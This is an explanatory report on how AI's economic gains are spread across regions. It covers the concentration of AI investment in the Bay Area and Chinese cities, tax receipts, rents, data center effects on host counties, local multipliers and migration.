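The San Francisco Bay Area and 13 other metropolitan areas had over half of America's AI activity in 2021, according to Brookings' *The geography of AI*, a think-tank report that counted patents, conference papers, job postings and startups. Axios reported in *A massive regional gap is opening around AI* that more than half of the 261 areas studied had no significant AI activity.

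Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) found that generative AI was starting to bring AI activity to newer places, but described the spread as modest. The top 30 metropolitan areas had 67 percent of AI job postings, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named 'AI Star Hub' in Brookings Report*, and more than 350 others shared the remaining third.

The Bay Area's share depends heavily on what is counted:

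| Measure | Bay Area's share of the US total |
|---|---|
| AI job postings (Brookings, 2025) | 13% |
| Venture deals of all kinds, January to September 2025 | 22% |
| AI papers, patents and companies (Brookings, 2021) | 25% |
| Venture capital for AI, 2025 | 75% |

The figure for deals comes from PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), and the one for AI venture capital comes from the Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2026), a local business group. Jobs that need AI skills are the most widely spread, probably because many of them are at hospitals, banks and factories that use AI. Investors' money is the least spread, and it goes to very few companies. Five companies received $195.6 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), more than all of California's startups raised in all of 2025. Where venture capital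 is recorded as going therefore depends largely on where a handful of companies have their head offices, though they may spend much of the money elsewhere, on chips and data centers.

Other American cities are well behind the Bay Area. The Bay Area Council Economic Institute counts 127 "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) there, 50 in New York, 20 in Boston, and 18 each in Los Angeles and Austin. *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reported that newer venture capital firms in New York raised a larger number of funds in 2026 than those in the Bay Area, for the first time in 20 years. But those funds can invest anywhere, and New York is a rich city too.

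In China, the best-known models come from even fewer places. The China Academy of Urban Planning and Design counted 169 landmark models launched worldwide between January 2025 and September 2026, mainly from 11 cities or urban regions, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cities Use Local Strengths to Play Leading Role*. The San Francisco Bay Area had 74. Chinese companies launched 60, of which 27 came from Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, and 24 from Beijing. Lesser-known models are more spread out. Shanghai can have had at most nine landmark models, but 169 large models there had passed government registration by mid-2026, compared with 259 in Beijing, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026).

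### How far invention has spread in the US and China

Patents give a longer record. *AI Patents in the United States and China* measures how far invention has spread with a simple index:

share from outside the early hubs = new AI patents from other places ÷ all new AI patents

The early hubs are the ten American metropolitan areas and ten Chinese cities that produced the most AI patents in the first five years of each country's data. In the United States, the share of AI patents from outside these hubs rose from 28 percent in 1981 to 48 percent in 2010 and has stayed near 50 percent since. In China, it grew from about 13 percent in the mid-2000s to 26 percent in 2023 and was still rising. At the same pace, China would need about three more decades to reach the American level.

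Whether this narrows regional gaps depends on which places are catching up. In the United States, they include Austin and Seattle, which were already prosperous. In China, new clusters have appeared in the capitals of inland provinces, many of which are poorer than the coast.

The study places each patent at its owner's address, so an invention from a company's branch laboratory is counted at the head office. The index is therefore a poor guide to where inventors work but a better one to where the profits go first. Ownership is also very uneven. When it was most concentrated, in the mid-2010s, 1 percent of patent holders owned just over half of American AI patents.

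### Who receives the profits

When a firm in a small town pays for AI, some of the money goes to the staff and owners of an AI company somewhere else. Suppose AI takes over work worth 1 percent of income in each region of the toy country. Firms pay an AI company in Capital what they used to pay local staff, and those staff find no other work. Upland and Midland each lose 1 percent of their income. Capital also loses 1 percent but receives the payments from all three regions. If all the money stays in Capital as pay and profit, Capital's income rises by 1.4 percent overall, and the ratio of its income to Upland's rises by 2.5 percent. If two-thirds of the money goes to chip makers and shareholders abroad, the ratio rises by only 0.8 percent.

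If competition forces AI companies to cut their prices, Upland's firms keep more of the savings and less money flows to Capital. DeepSeek, for example, adds to this competition by publishing models that anyone can download and run. So this channel widens the gap most if a few companies can keep charging high prices for the best models.

Shareholders can live anywhere, but the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and many of them live in places such as New York, Connecticut and the Bay Area. Pension and index funds spread some of the gains, so a retired teacher in Mississippi may own a little of Nvidia. Before a company is listed on the stock market, though, its founders, staff and large investors own nearly all of it. Anthropic went public only in late 2026, and OpenAI had filed to do so by June, according to Mission Local (2026),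 a San Francisco news site.

The usual figures for regional gaps leave out most of the resulting fortunes. Waldron and Ballard (2026), in *What does $20 billion look like?*, put the fortune of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at $20 billion, or about $24,000 for every resident of San Francisco. Official American figures for regional income count shares that employees receive as pay but leave out gains in the value of shares, even when the owner sells them. The wealth gap between regions can therefore widen much faster than the income gap.

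### What California's tax receipts show

California's income tax receipts show how much of the money reaches the state's residents. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget, reports in *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) that stock pay at ten large technology companies now accounts for about 13 percent of the income tax that employers withhold, or roughly $14 billion a year. The share was about 10 percent in 2025 and a little over 6 percent three years earlier, according to CalMatters (2026).

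These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on the regional gap. California withholds about 10 percent of stock pay, so $14 billion in tax implies about $140 billion in pay, or $3,500 for each of the state's 39 million residents. If stock pay had stayed at 6 percent of withholding, it would be about $1,500 per resident. The increase is about $2,000 per resident, or about 2 percent of average income in a state that was already one of the richest. Not all of the increase is due to AI, since some of the companies also sell phones and advertising, but the figure leaves out Anthropic, whose stock market listing alone brought the state about $1 billion in November 2026.

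Other listings may bring in less than the state once hoped. Facebook's 2012 listing valued the company at $104 billion and produced $1.3 billion in state taxes, according to The Next Web, and AI companies are worth several times as much. But many AI employees now pay tax on shares as they earn them or sell some before the listing, so the state has already collected part of the tax. Others borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which postpones the tax.

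Very little of the gain comes from taxing the companies themselves. In 2026, California raised its forecast for personal income tax by $36.7 billion and its forecast for corporation tax by only $1.7 billion, after adjusting for a change in how some businesses pay. California taxes residents on all their income, but it taxes companies only on a share of their profits equal to the share of their sales made in the state. An AI company in San Francisco with customers across the country therefore owes California tax on only a small part of its profits.

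State taxes pass some of the gains on to poorer parts of California, such as the Central Valley, because the state helps pay for schools and health care there. Mississippi gets a share only through federal taxes and spending. San Francisco collects surprisingly little of the gains in tax, because California does not let cities tax income. Mission Local expects the main local effects of the listings to be on expensive housing, local services, startups and professional firms.

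The gains could also disappear quickly. In *The 2027-28 Budget* (November 2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office described the stock market boom as an apparent speculative bubble and estimated that a crash would leave California with deficits of more than $30 billion a year. A crash would narrow the gap between California and poorer states, mostly by making Californians poorer.

### San Francisco's boom has raised rents more than jobs

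San Francisco companies received 60 percent of American venture capital for AI between 2023 and 2025, according to the city's chief economist, Egan (2026), in *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery*. Earlier technology booms brought in much less money but many more jobs:

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–13 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area venture capital, in 2025 dollars | about $130 billion | about $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
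| Change in San Francisco's technology jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all San Francisco jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

Egan says AI companies need fewer people and more equipment than earlier technology firms, and that the rest of the city's technology sector was shrinking at the same time, probably in part because of AI. Older technology companies have also been moving a growing share of their payroll out of the city. The latest boom coincided with the shift to working from home, which emptied the city's offices, so comparing it with earlier booms is not entirely fair to AI. Without AI, the losses might have been larger.

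San Francisco wages fell by 3.2 percent in 2025, according to the American bank PNC's *Regional Economics Analysis* (2026). The city's economy picked up in 2026, but most of the new jobs were in health care and tourism, and technology employment grew only modestly, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026).

The clearest effect has been on housing. Asking rents rose by 14 percent between March and July 2026, and house prices were growing at double-digit annual rates while prices in the rest of the state fell. Egan found that San Francisco had both the highest and the fastest-growing rents among the 100 largest American cities. A 14 percent increase takes almost another 5 percent of a tenant's income if she already spends a third of it on rent. Much of the industry's gain therefore goes to people who own property in the city, while renters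 who work outside the industry, such as nurses, may end up worse off.

Some of San Francisco's gains may also come from other rich cities such as Seattle, where technology companies have been cutting jobs. If AI mostly moves the technology industry from one rich region to another, San Francisco will pull ahead, but the gap between rich and poor regions won't change much.

### Attempts to spread the industry

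The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $10 billion for Tech Hubs, a program to build technology clusters outside the leading cities, but Congress has provided only a small part of that money. The Commerce Department chose 31 hubs in 2023 and awarded 12 of them $504 million in 2024, including one in Tulsa that works on autonomous systems. In 2025 it took back $210 million that it had promised to six more hubs. California's startups raised slightly more than $504 million in venture capital on an average day that year. The program is too new to judge by its results, but its funding alone is too small to change where the AI industry is concentrated.

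In a 2021 report, Brookings identified 21 metropolitan areas that owed much of their strength in AI to federal funding for local universities. This suggests that governments can create AI research in new places. Turning that research into companies is harder, and these areas had not become major centers of AI business.

The European Union is supporting "AI factories," which are supercomputers with staff who help startups and researchers use them. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 in 16 countries, including one in Kajaani, a small town in northern Finland. But startups can use a supercomputer from anywhere, so a company in Helsinki may benefit more than one in Kajaani. The AI factories are too new to have had a measurable effect on regional incomes.

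China started naming AI pilot zones in 2019 and had 18 by the end of 2021. They include inland cities such as Xi'an and Zhengzhou, and Harbin in the struggling northeast. But the government started with Beijing and Shanghai, which were already ahead, so a simple comparison between pilot cities and others would overstate the policy's effect. *AI Patents in the United States and China* notes that the new inland clusters are consistent with government efforts to spread research, but does not test whether those efforts caused them.

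Chinese cities have also specialized in different parts of the industry. Chongqing, a center of car manufacturing, is applying AI to self-driving cars and supply chains, and Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, makes chips. Incomes in Anhui are below the national average, but Hefei is home to the memory chip maker ChangXin, which became the most valuable company on China's mainland stock market when it went public in July 2026, according to Global Times. Hefei's city government was one of its early investors. A city that owns shares keeps part of the profits even if the other shareholders live elsewhere, but its taxpayers also lose money if the company fails.

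## What data centers bring to the regions that host them

A region with no AI companies can still host the industry's data centers. A large campus typically costs between $500 million and $2 billion, and companies have built many of them in small towns and on farmland. Much of that money pays for chips, generators and other equipment made elsewhere, and few people work in the buildings once they are finished. The effect on the gap between regions depends on the economic benefits that remain after construction ends.

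### What decides a site

Developers choosing a site for a data center look first for electricity. A single large facility can use as much power as about 80,000 homes, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, and few local grids have that much to spare. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews research on how developers choose sites and ranks a fast connection to the grid highest, closely followed by fiber-optic cables. Developers also look for cool weather, which lowers cooling costs, and cheap land with room to expand, and they avoid places prone to floods or earthquakes. Droughts have made water more important, but companies often build where water is scarce if power is plentiful.

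Fiber matters less than it used to in choosing where to build a data center. Developers now choose a site for its electricity and expect telecom companies to bring the fiber to them, according to a telecom executive quoted in the Badger Institute's *For some users, microseconds count, so proximity is important*. This can give a rural area faster internet than it would otherwise have had. Going by earlier evidence on broadband, the faster internet may bring some jobs but probably not higher pay.

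How close a data center must be to its users depends on the work it does. A signal in a fiber-optic cable covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so using a computer 1,000 kilometers away adds about 10 milliseconds to each reply. That makes no difference to training a model, which can take months while no customer is waiting. Training also connects thousands of chips on one site, so it needs a huge power supply there, but the site can be remote. *The Underground Layer That Decides Which AI Data Centers Get Built*, an industry article, gives the campuses around Abilene, Texas, as an example of such a site. Self-driving cars, connected factories and robotic surgery, however, need computers nearby.

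Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice an extra 10 milliseconds of delay, and an AI agent that works alone for hours could run almost anywhere. If such work becomes a larger share of AI computing, remote regions could host more of that computing. So far, though, Ma finds that the main American clusters are in Northern Virginia, Dallas-Fort Worth and Phoenix, all large metropolitan areas.

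### Why a simple comparison of counties misleads

Companies build data centers in places with good infrastructure, which often do well even without one. Counties that host data centers were already growing faster than others before the facilities arrived, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Suppose jobs grew by 12 percent over ten years in host counties and by 8 percent elsewhere. The data centers seem to have added 4 percentage points, but if the host counties would have grown by 11 percent anyway, the true effect is 1 point.

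Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), try to solve this problem with a shift-share design, the method used in the robot studies:

predicted data center growth = county's historical suitability × growth of data centers abroad

As with robots, growth abroad should be unrelated to events in any one American county. The difficulty is finding a measure of suitability that affects the local economy only through data centers.

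The first version, from May 2026, used a county's distance to the nearest node of the long-haul fiber network and its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. The population share was a much stronger predictor. For 1995 to 2020, its estimate was about 40 times its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), compared with about eight times for distance to fiber. This is a serious weakness because counties with many graduates also gained from office computers and the advanced internet in those years, and the method may attribute some of that growth to data centers.

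A revised version drops the college measure and relies on the history of the fiber network. Negotiating with every landowner along a long cable route is slow and expensive, so telecom companies often laid cable beside railroads, where a continuous route already existed. Terrain had made some long-distance routes much cheaper to build than others, so it still influences which counties have fiber. A data center also needs an access point to join the cable, and these exist only in some places along the route.

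Two counties with similar economies may therefore differ in how easily a data center can connect. When worldwide demand for computing grows, the better-connected county should get more data centers for reasons unrelated to how its economy is doing. Alvarez and colleagues report that this measure does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern expansion began. But flat land along a railroad also suits highways and warehouses, which grew in the same years, so some of the growth the method attributes to data centers could still have come from logistics.

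### What host counties gained

Most effects have the same direction in the revised version. Employment and the number of businesses rose and stayed higher, construction gained mostly in the early years, and house prices rose. The table shows the May version's estimates of what happened in a county when its cumulative data center revenue doubled. Figures in parentheses could be due to chance.

| Effect of doubling data center revenue | 1995–2005 | 1995–2010 | 1995–2020 | 1995–2020, compared within states |
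|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +1.5% | +4.5% | +2.7% | (+1.8%) |
| Construction jobs | +52% | +39% | +5% | (+0.2%) |
| Data-processing jobs | (+7%) | (−8%) | +23% | +19% |
| Tax returns filed | +1.5% | +3.5% | +4.2% | +3.0% |
| Total wages on tax returns | +1.4% | +2.8% | +4.2% | +4.0% |
| Total income on tax returns | +1.5% | +3.9% | +5.8% | +4.8% |

The estimated effect of data centers on total jobs is not very stable. For 1995 to 2015 it was small enough to be due to chance, and comparing only counties in the same state also makes it uncertain. The evidence for a gain in data-processing jobs is stronger, but these jobs make up less than 1 percent of a typical county's employment.

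The last three rows of the table matter most for the regional gap because they are totals for the whole county. By 2020, total wages and the number of tax returns had grown by the same percentage, so wages per return had not changed. Total income per return, which also includes investment income, had risen by about 1.6 percent in 25 years. In comparisons within states, wages per return rose by about 1 percent and income per return by about 1.7 percent. Data centers seem to have increased the size of host counties more than the pay of the people in them.

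Doubling data center revenue added about 12 percentage points to the growth of a county's house prices between 1995 and 2020, or 9 points when comparing counties within the same state. These estimates may be too high, since prices rose quickly in educated counties for many other reasons. Higher prices benefit homeowners but hurt renters.

### How few people a data center employs

Most large data center campuses need 50 to 200 people to run them. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties that got their first data center with similar counties that had none, before and after the opening. In the first three years, employment rose by 0.9 percent and wages by 1.1 percent in the host counties relative to the others. In the longer term, the gains reached 3.5 percent for employment and 5 percent for wages. Counties that attracted several data centers within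 five years gained more than those with only one.

The gains were concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by about 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. In less populous counties, gains in jobs and wages were negligible, though unemployment fell slightly. A data center in a metropolitan area can hire contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers who already work there, while a rural one often brings them in from outside the county.

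Alvarez and colleagues point out a weakness in Yue and Zeng's method. Companies do not open a first data center in a county at random, and similar counties without one may lack something that also matters for growth. Economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, in their work for Brookings, instead compared places where companies built data centers with places where companies announced one but later canceled it. These two groups should be more alike, since developers had picked both.

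Bahar and Wright found that employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over ten years, or about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. The estimate relies on only 52 canceled projects, and some of those may have failed because of local problems, such as a shortage of power, that also held back the rest of the economy. They have already revised all three results after enlarging their sample, so the figures may change again.

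A third, higher estimate comes from economists at the MIT Center for Real Estate, who studied 1,584 American data centers that opened between 2000 and 2023, according to Corbett (2026), in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*. They found that a host area gained about 2.74 jobs per megawatt of capacity after three to five years, mostly in transportation, warehousing and professional services, with little effect on shops and restaurants. At that rate, a 200-megawatt campus would bring about 550 jobs.

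Business groups give much larger numbers. A mid-sized data center can support 5,200 jobs, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026). By the MIT estimate, that many lasting local jobs would take about 1,900 megawatts of data center capacity, several times that of most campuses. Counts of jobs "supported" can include temporary work and jobs held by people who would have been employed anyway.

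### Tax revenue gained and given up

For some counties, tax revenue is a much larger benefit than jobs. Loudoun County in Northern Virginia has more data centers than any other American county. They provide roughly a third of the county government's revenue, mostly through a tax on computer equipment. This helped the county cut its real estate tax from $1.135 per $100 of value in 2015 to $0.805 in 2025. The owner of a $700,000 house pays about $2,300 a year less than at the old rate. But the revenue could shrink quickly, because servers lose most of their value within a few years and companies may not keep replacing them at the same pace.

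Virginia does not charge sales tax on data center equipment. This exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings, or about $180 per resident. People in the old coal counties of southwestern Virginia bear part of that cost, while much of the property tax from data centers goes to Loudoun County, near Washington, which has one of the highest household incomes of any American county.

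The exemption is a loss for Virginia only if companies would have built there without it. Bahar and Wright found that state incentives were about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centers, which companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft build for their own computing. They think power, land and fiber determine where those centers are built. Incentives were 62 percent of investment in counties with colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other companies, so they may matter more there. Virginia's legislative auditors, however, estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment that received the exemption would otherwise have gone to another state. That was before the AI boom, when power was easier to find and a tax break could more easily change where a company built.

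### Power prices, water and pollution

Adding a large customer to a grid can raise or lower everyone else's bills. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, has fixed costs of $60 million for its wires and power plants, and spends 6 cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour. It has to charge 12 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. If a data center buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours and the existing equipment can supply them, the fixed costs are spread over more sales and the price falls to 11 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $24 million a year on new plants and lines, the price rises to 13 cents.

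Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that residential electricity prices in American states fell by about 0.4 percent for every 10 percent increase in data center capacity between 2015 and 2024. To test whether data centers caused the decline, they predicted each state's data centers from the length of highway planned there in 1947. Highway length is a weak predictor, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also warn that supply shortages could reverse the result. The lead economist works at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by power companies.

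County studies suggest the opposite. Yue and Zeng found that electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened, in places where the utility's area was small enough to isolate the effect. In the May version of the NBER study, the estimated effect on prices up to 2020 was 0.009 for each 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue. Alvarez and colleagues label such numbers as approximate percentage changes, which would make the effect 0.9 percent. But on that scale, the average county's price rose by only 0.038, or about 4 percent, between 1995 and 2020, while American electricity prices in fact rose by about half. The figures make more sense as dollars per kilowatt-hour. Prices would then have risen by 3.8 cents on average, and a doubling of data center revenue would have added about 0.6 cents, or roughly 6 percent of the 2020 price. The effect disappears when the economists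 compare counties within states, perhaps because large utilities charge similar prices across many counties.

The two sets of results can be consistent, since a local grid may need new equipment while the state as a whole has power to spare. Spare power is now scarcer. On the PJM grid, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, the cost of power supply rose within one year by $12.5 billion, to $14.7 billion, and nearly two-thirds of the increase came from data centers, according to Brookings. If customers paid all of that share, it would come to about $125 a year per person, including in poorer places without data centers.

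Withdrawals by public water systems also increased in host counties and stayed higher, according to the revised NBER study. Pollution from the power plants that supply data centers causes about $25 billion a year in health and climate damage across the country, according to *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026). Texas and Virginia account for 30 percent of that damage.

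Data centers could also bring a host region investment in new power plants, but the evidence is thin. Ma estimates that a 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center floor area is associated with only about 3 more megawatts of generating capacity, while a large campus uses 100 to 500 megawatts. Capacity seems to rise about three years after a county's first data center opens, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

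### China's "East Data, West Computing"

China has tried to use data centers to develop its poorer regions. In 2022 the government began a program called "East Data, West Computing," which sends computing work from the crowded coast to places with cheap land, cool weather and plenty of wind, solar or hydropower. Three of its eight national hubs are in the rich east, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing. New data centers in the western hubs must get most of their electricity from renewable sources, 80 percent according to TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces*.

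Much new capacity has gone to Inner Mongolia. In the city of Ulanqab, a few hours by road from Beijing, companies including DeepSeek are building giant data centers, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). The area is expected to have more computing capacity than Beijing and Shanghai by 2028. The region around Shanghai is still competitive because its connections are better, but expensive electricity and limits on electricity use may slow its growth.

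China's AI computing capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, and the country used 71.4 percent of its computing facilities, according to official figures reported by Global Times. Many machines in the west could still be idle. If capacity were split evenly between east and west and the eastern half ran at 85 percent, the western half would run at only about 58 percent. Beijing is worried enough about overcapacity to require national approval for large projects. Some inland centers are busy, including one in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei province with cheap hydropower, which runs at over 80 percent. But that center has less than 0.01 percent of the country's AI capacity.

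The benefits to residents of western China are less clear. Guizhou, one of the country's poorest provinces, hosts data centers for Huawei and other technology companies. Local people have better jobs and infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026), but researchers doubt that the economic benefits are large. The centers may not raise income per person much, and the province is heavily in debt, according to China Money Network's *China’s Data Center Expansion* (2026). By official figures, disposable income per person in Guizhou rose from about 61 percent of the national average in 2013 to about 69 percent in 2023. But the government was also spending heavily on roads and poverty relief there, and no study has separated the effect of data centers from the effect of that spending.

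The location of the centers also limits how much they can narrow China's regional gaps. Inner Mongolia's income per person is already close to the national average because of its coal and other minerals. Gansu and Guizhou, which are much poorer, would gain more from the same investment.

### Europe's crowded grids and the pull of the north

Europe's data centers have clustered around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, which are among the richest places in their countries. They grew there because banks, business customers and the main internet exchanges were already nearby. In Ireland, data centers use more than a fifth of all metered electricity, mostly around Dublin, where the grid operator has largely stopped connecting new ones. Amsterdam has restricted them too.

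Full grids in these cities push developers toward the Nordic countries, which have cool weather and cheap hydro and wind power. Google turned a former paper mill in Hamina, a small Finnish port, into a data center, and Meta built one in Luleå, in the far north of Sweden. The area around Hamina has lost many paper jobs and residents, so new investment there goes to a struggling region, whereas northern Sweden already has high output per person thanks to its iron mines. Some Nordic data centers also send their waste heat to nearby homes, a benefit that stays in the town.

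Nordic regions with cheap power may still have to wait for new power lines before they can host data centers. Even where a site can join the grid, a reliable supply may require costly upgrades, as Ma notes. An announced project may therefore never bring the region any money.

### Does hosting narrow the gap after construction ends?

In a hypothetical rural county of 50,000 people, income is $45,000 per person, or $2.25 billion in total. A company builds a 200-megawatt campus there for $1 billion. During the two years of construction, 1,000 workers earn $80,000 each, and half of them live in the county.

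| | Amount per year | Share of county income |
|---|---|---|
| Local construction pay, for two years | $40 million | 1.8% |
| Pay of 100 permanent staff, at $90,000 each | $9 million | 0.4% |
| Pay of 550 workers at the MIT rate, at $60,000 each | $33 million | 1.5% |
| Property tax at 1% of the campus's cost | $10 million | 0.4% |
| Household power bills 5% higher | −$1.8 million | −0.1% |

After construction, the campus raises residents' total pay by an amount equal to 0.4 to 1.5 percent of the county's income. The lower figure is more likely for a rural county, because the MIT rate is an average that includes metropolitan areas, and Yue and Zeng found hardly any wider job growth outside them. The gain per person is smaller still if newcomers take the jobs. The county's output per person could rise by a tenth or more because the campus sells a lot of computing, but most of the revenue would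 go to chip makers and shareholders in other regions.

Data centers have a tiny effect on the income of a whole state. If Mississippi hosted 3,000 megawatts of data centers and gained jobs at the MIT rate, its income would rise by about 0.3 percent. By comparison, Connecticut's income per person is 81 percent higher than Mississippi's.

Hosting data centers has probably widened the gap between American metropolitan and rural areas slightly so far, because metropolitan counties have had most of the lasting gains in jobs and wages. It can still help a poor county catch up, mainly through tax revenue. Existing studies mostly cover data centers that opened before the AI boom, and some of the newest campuses cost many times as much. A county of 20,000 people that taxed a $10 billion campus at 1 percent would collect $5,000 a year for each resident. If it had given the company a 90 percent tax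 discount to attract it, the county would collect $500.

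## How local spending, migration and housing pass the effects on

When a data center hires a technician, the host county gains her pay, and whatever she spends locally becomes income for other people there. If she eats out, a restaurant may need another cook, who spends some of his own pay nearby. Layoffs reduce local spending and income in the same way. AI can therefore change the incomes of people whose work it cannot do, and its effect on the gap between regions depends partly on where people spend their money and whether they can move.

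### How one lost job costs others

The local multiplier is the total change in local income or jobs for each one gained or lost at the start. If each dollar of income creates a further r dollars of income in the same region, and each of those does the same, the total is:

local multiplier = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

*Economic Multipliers*, Miller's guide for rural communities in Arkansas, gives the example of a place that respends 40 cents of each dollar it receives. One dollar leads to 40 cents of further local spending, then 16 cents, then 6, and so on, for a total of $1.66. This share, r, is smaller than the share people spend in local shops, because a supermarket passes most of its takings on to suppliers elsewhere.

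Small towns usually respend a smaller share of their income locally (r), since their residents drive to bigger places for hospitals, cars and furniture. Suppose AI eliminates jobs that provide 2 percent of income in both a city, where r is 0.4, and a small town, where r is 0.2. The city's multiplier is 1.67, so it loses 3.3 percent of its income in total. The town's multiplier is 1.25, so it loses 2.5 percent. The town's residents also spend less in the other places where they shop, which may include the city.

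Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Realistic Local Job Multipliers*, found that the long-run multiplier was similar in large and small commuting areas. They studied how American areas responded when national demand rose for the industries they specialize in. For every 100 new jobs, about 40 others appeared almost at once, rising to about 90 within two years. Land prices and wages then rose and drove some employers away, leaving about 50 extra jobs after five years, a multiplier of about 1.5. Big places have more shops and suppliers, but their costs also rise more. In a single county the multiplier was only 1.1, because many of the extra jobs were across the county line.

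Technology hubs are the exception. Bartik and Sotherland found a multiplier of 2.9 for high-tech jobs in areas that already had many of them, compared with 1.7 in areas with an average number. If the multiplier is the same for losses as for gains, losing 100 programming jobs in San Jose would eliminate 190 other jobs in the area.

In the earlier example, the city lost 3 percent of its income and the rural region 1.8 percent when a tenth of the exposed work disappeared. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise those losses to 4.5 and 2.7 percent, and the ratio of city to rural income would fall by about 1.8 percent instead of 1.2. The estimates with the multiplier are probably too high, since cooks and shop assistants earn less than the office workers whose spending supported them. The multiplier increases AI's initial effect on the gap by up to half within about five years, whether that effect widens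 or narrows the gap.

### Could automation feed on itself?

Each round of lost spending is smaller than the last, so the chain normally dies out. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which it continues because lower spending gives other firms a reason to automate too. The title refers to the "big push", an old idea in development economics that a factory opening alone in a poor country may find too few customers, but if many open together, each factory's workers buy the others' products.

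In Banerjee and Wang's model, a region's firms sell services such as law, design and accounting, and all of them already use AI. Each firm either keeps a full team working alongside the AI or hands part of the team's work to it. A team is a fixed cost because the firm pays salaries even in bad months. The firm pays for AI only when it has a job to do, but the fees go to a company outside the region.

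Here is an example of the trap, using invented numbers. A full team costs $1 million a year, and a firm that keeps its full team has 80 cents left of each sales dollar after paying for AI. A firm that gives half the team's work to AI saves $500,000 in salaries but has only 60 cents left of each dollar, because it buys more AI and clients pay less for the result. Clients outside the region spend $2.1 million at each firm, and the region's workers spend half their wages on local services. Each firm therefore sells $2.6 million if all keep their full teams and $2.35 million if all automate.

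| Yearly profit of one firm | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | $1.08 million | $0.88 million |
| It automates half the team | $1.06 million | $0.91 million |

Each firm does best by copying the others. All firms earn $170,000 more when everyone keeps a team than when everyone automates, but a firm that rebuilt its team while the others stayed automated would lose $30,000. Expectations can therefore decide the outcome. If firms expect local sales to shrink, they cut staff, which makes sales shrink.

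With these numbers, the trap exists only if AI can do between about 47 and 52 percent of the team's work. Below that range, the savings are too small and firms keep their teams even when sales are poor, while above it they automate even when sales are good. If workers spent a fifth of their wages on local services instead of half, with the same total sales, the range would shrink to between 50 and 52 percent. As AI improved, it would soon pass through such a narrow range, and the trap would mainly bring forward layoffs that were coming anyway.

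The trap also requires human teams to earn more from each sales dollar than AI does without them, because otherwise firms have no reason to keep them in a good market. And it requires that displaced workers don't replace most of their lost pay. In the example, the trap disappears if they quickly recover 60 percent of it from new jobs or government benefits. Falling wages also narrow the range, because they make teams cheaper to keep.

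Local ownership does not solve the problem in this model. If residents own the firms, the saved salaries return to them as dividends, and they spend some of that money nearby. But an automated firm still sends more of each sales dollar to the AI company, and Banerjee and Wang find that the trap can then occur under a wider range of conditions. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds the opposite in a similar model, where owners' spending offsets part of the damage. Firms in that model automate too much regardless of what neighboring firms do, because each saves its whole payroll but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

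The two models also lead to different policies. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a government would have to tax automation or subsidize jobs permanently. In Banerjee and Wang's model, automated firms could pay firms that keep their teams, much as carmakers that sell few electric cars buy credits from those that sell many. These payments would stop once the teams were back.

Both models are theoretical, and nobody has yet observed such a trap. Banerjee and Wang also assume that workers cannot leave the region and that AI never makes a service of a given quality cheaper for customers. The trap would be weaker if workers could leave, or if cheaper services left residents with more money to spend on other things. If the trap is real, it would probably widen the regional gap, because firms with many clients elsewhere are less exposed to it. A New York law firm with national clients would lose less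 when its neighbors laid off staff than a Saginaw firm whose clients all live nearby.

### Why migration evens out less than it used to

For about a century, Americans moved from poor states to rich ones, which helped narrow the gap between them. Newcomers held down wages where they arrived, while those who stayed behind faced less competition for jobs. Ganong and Shoag argue that housing broke this mechanism. Workers of every skill level move to productive places if builders can put up enough homes there. Otherwise, rents rise, and the increase matters most to people on low pay.

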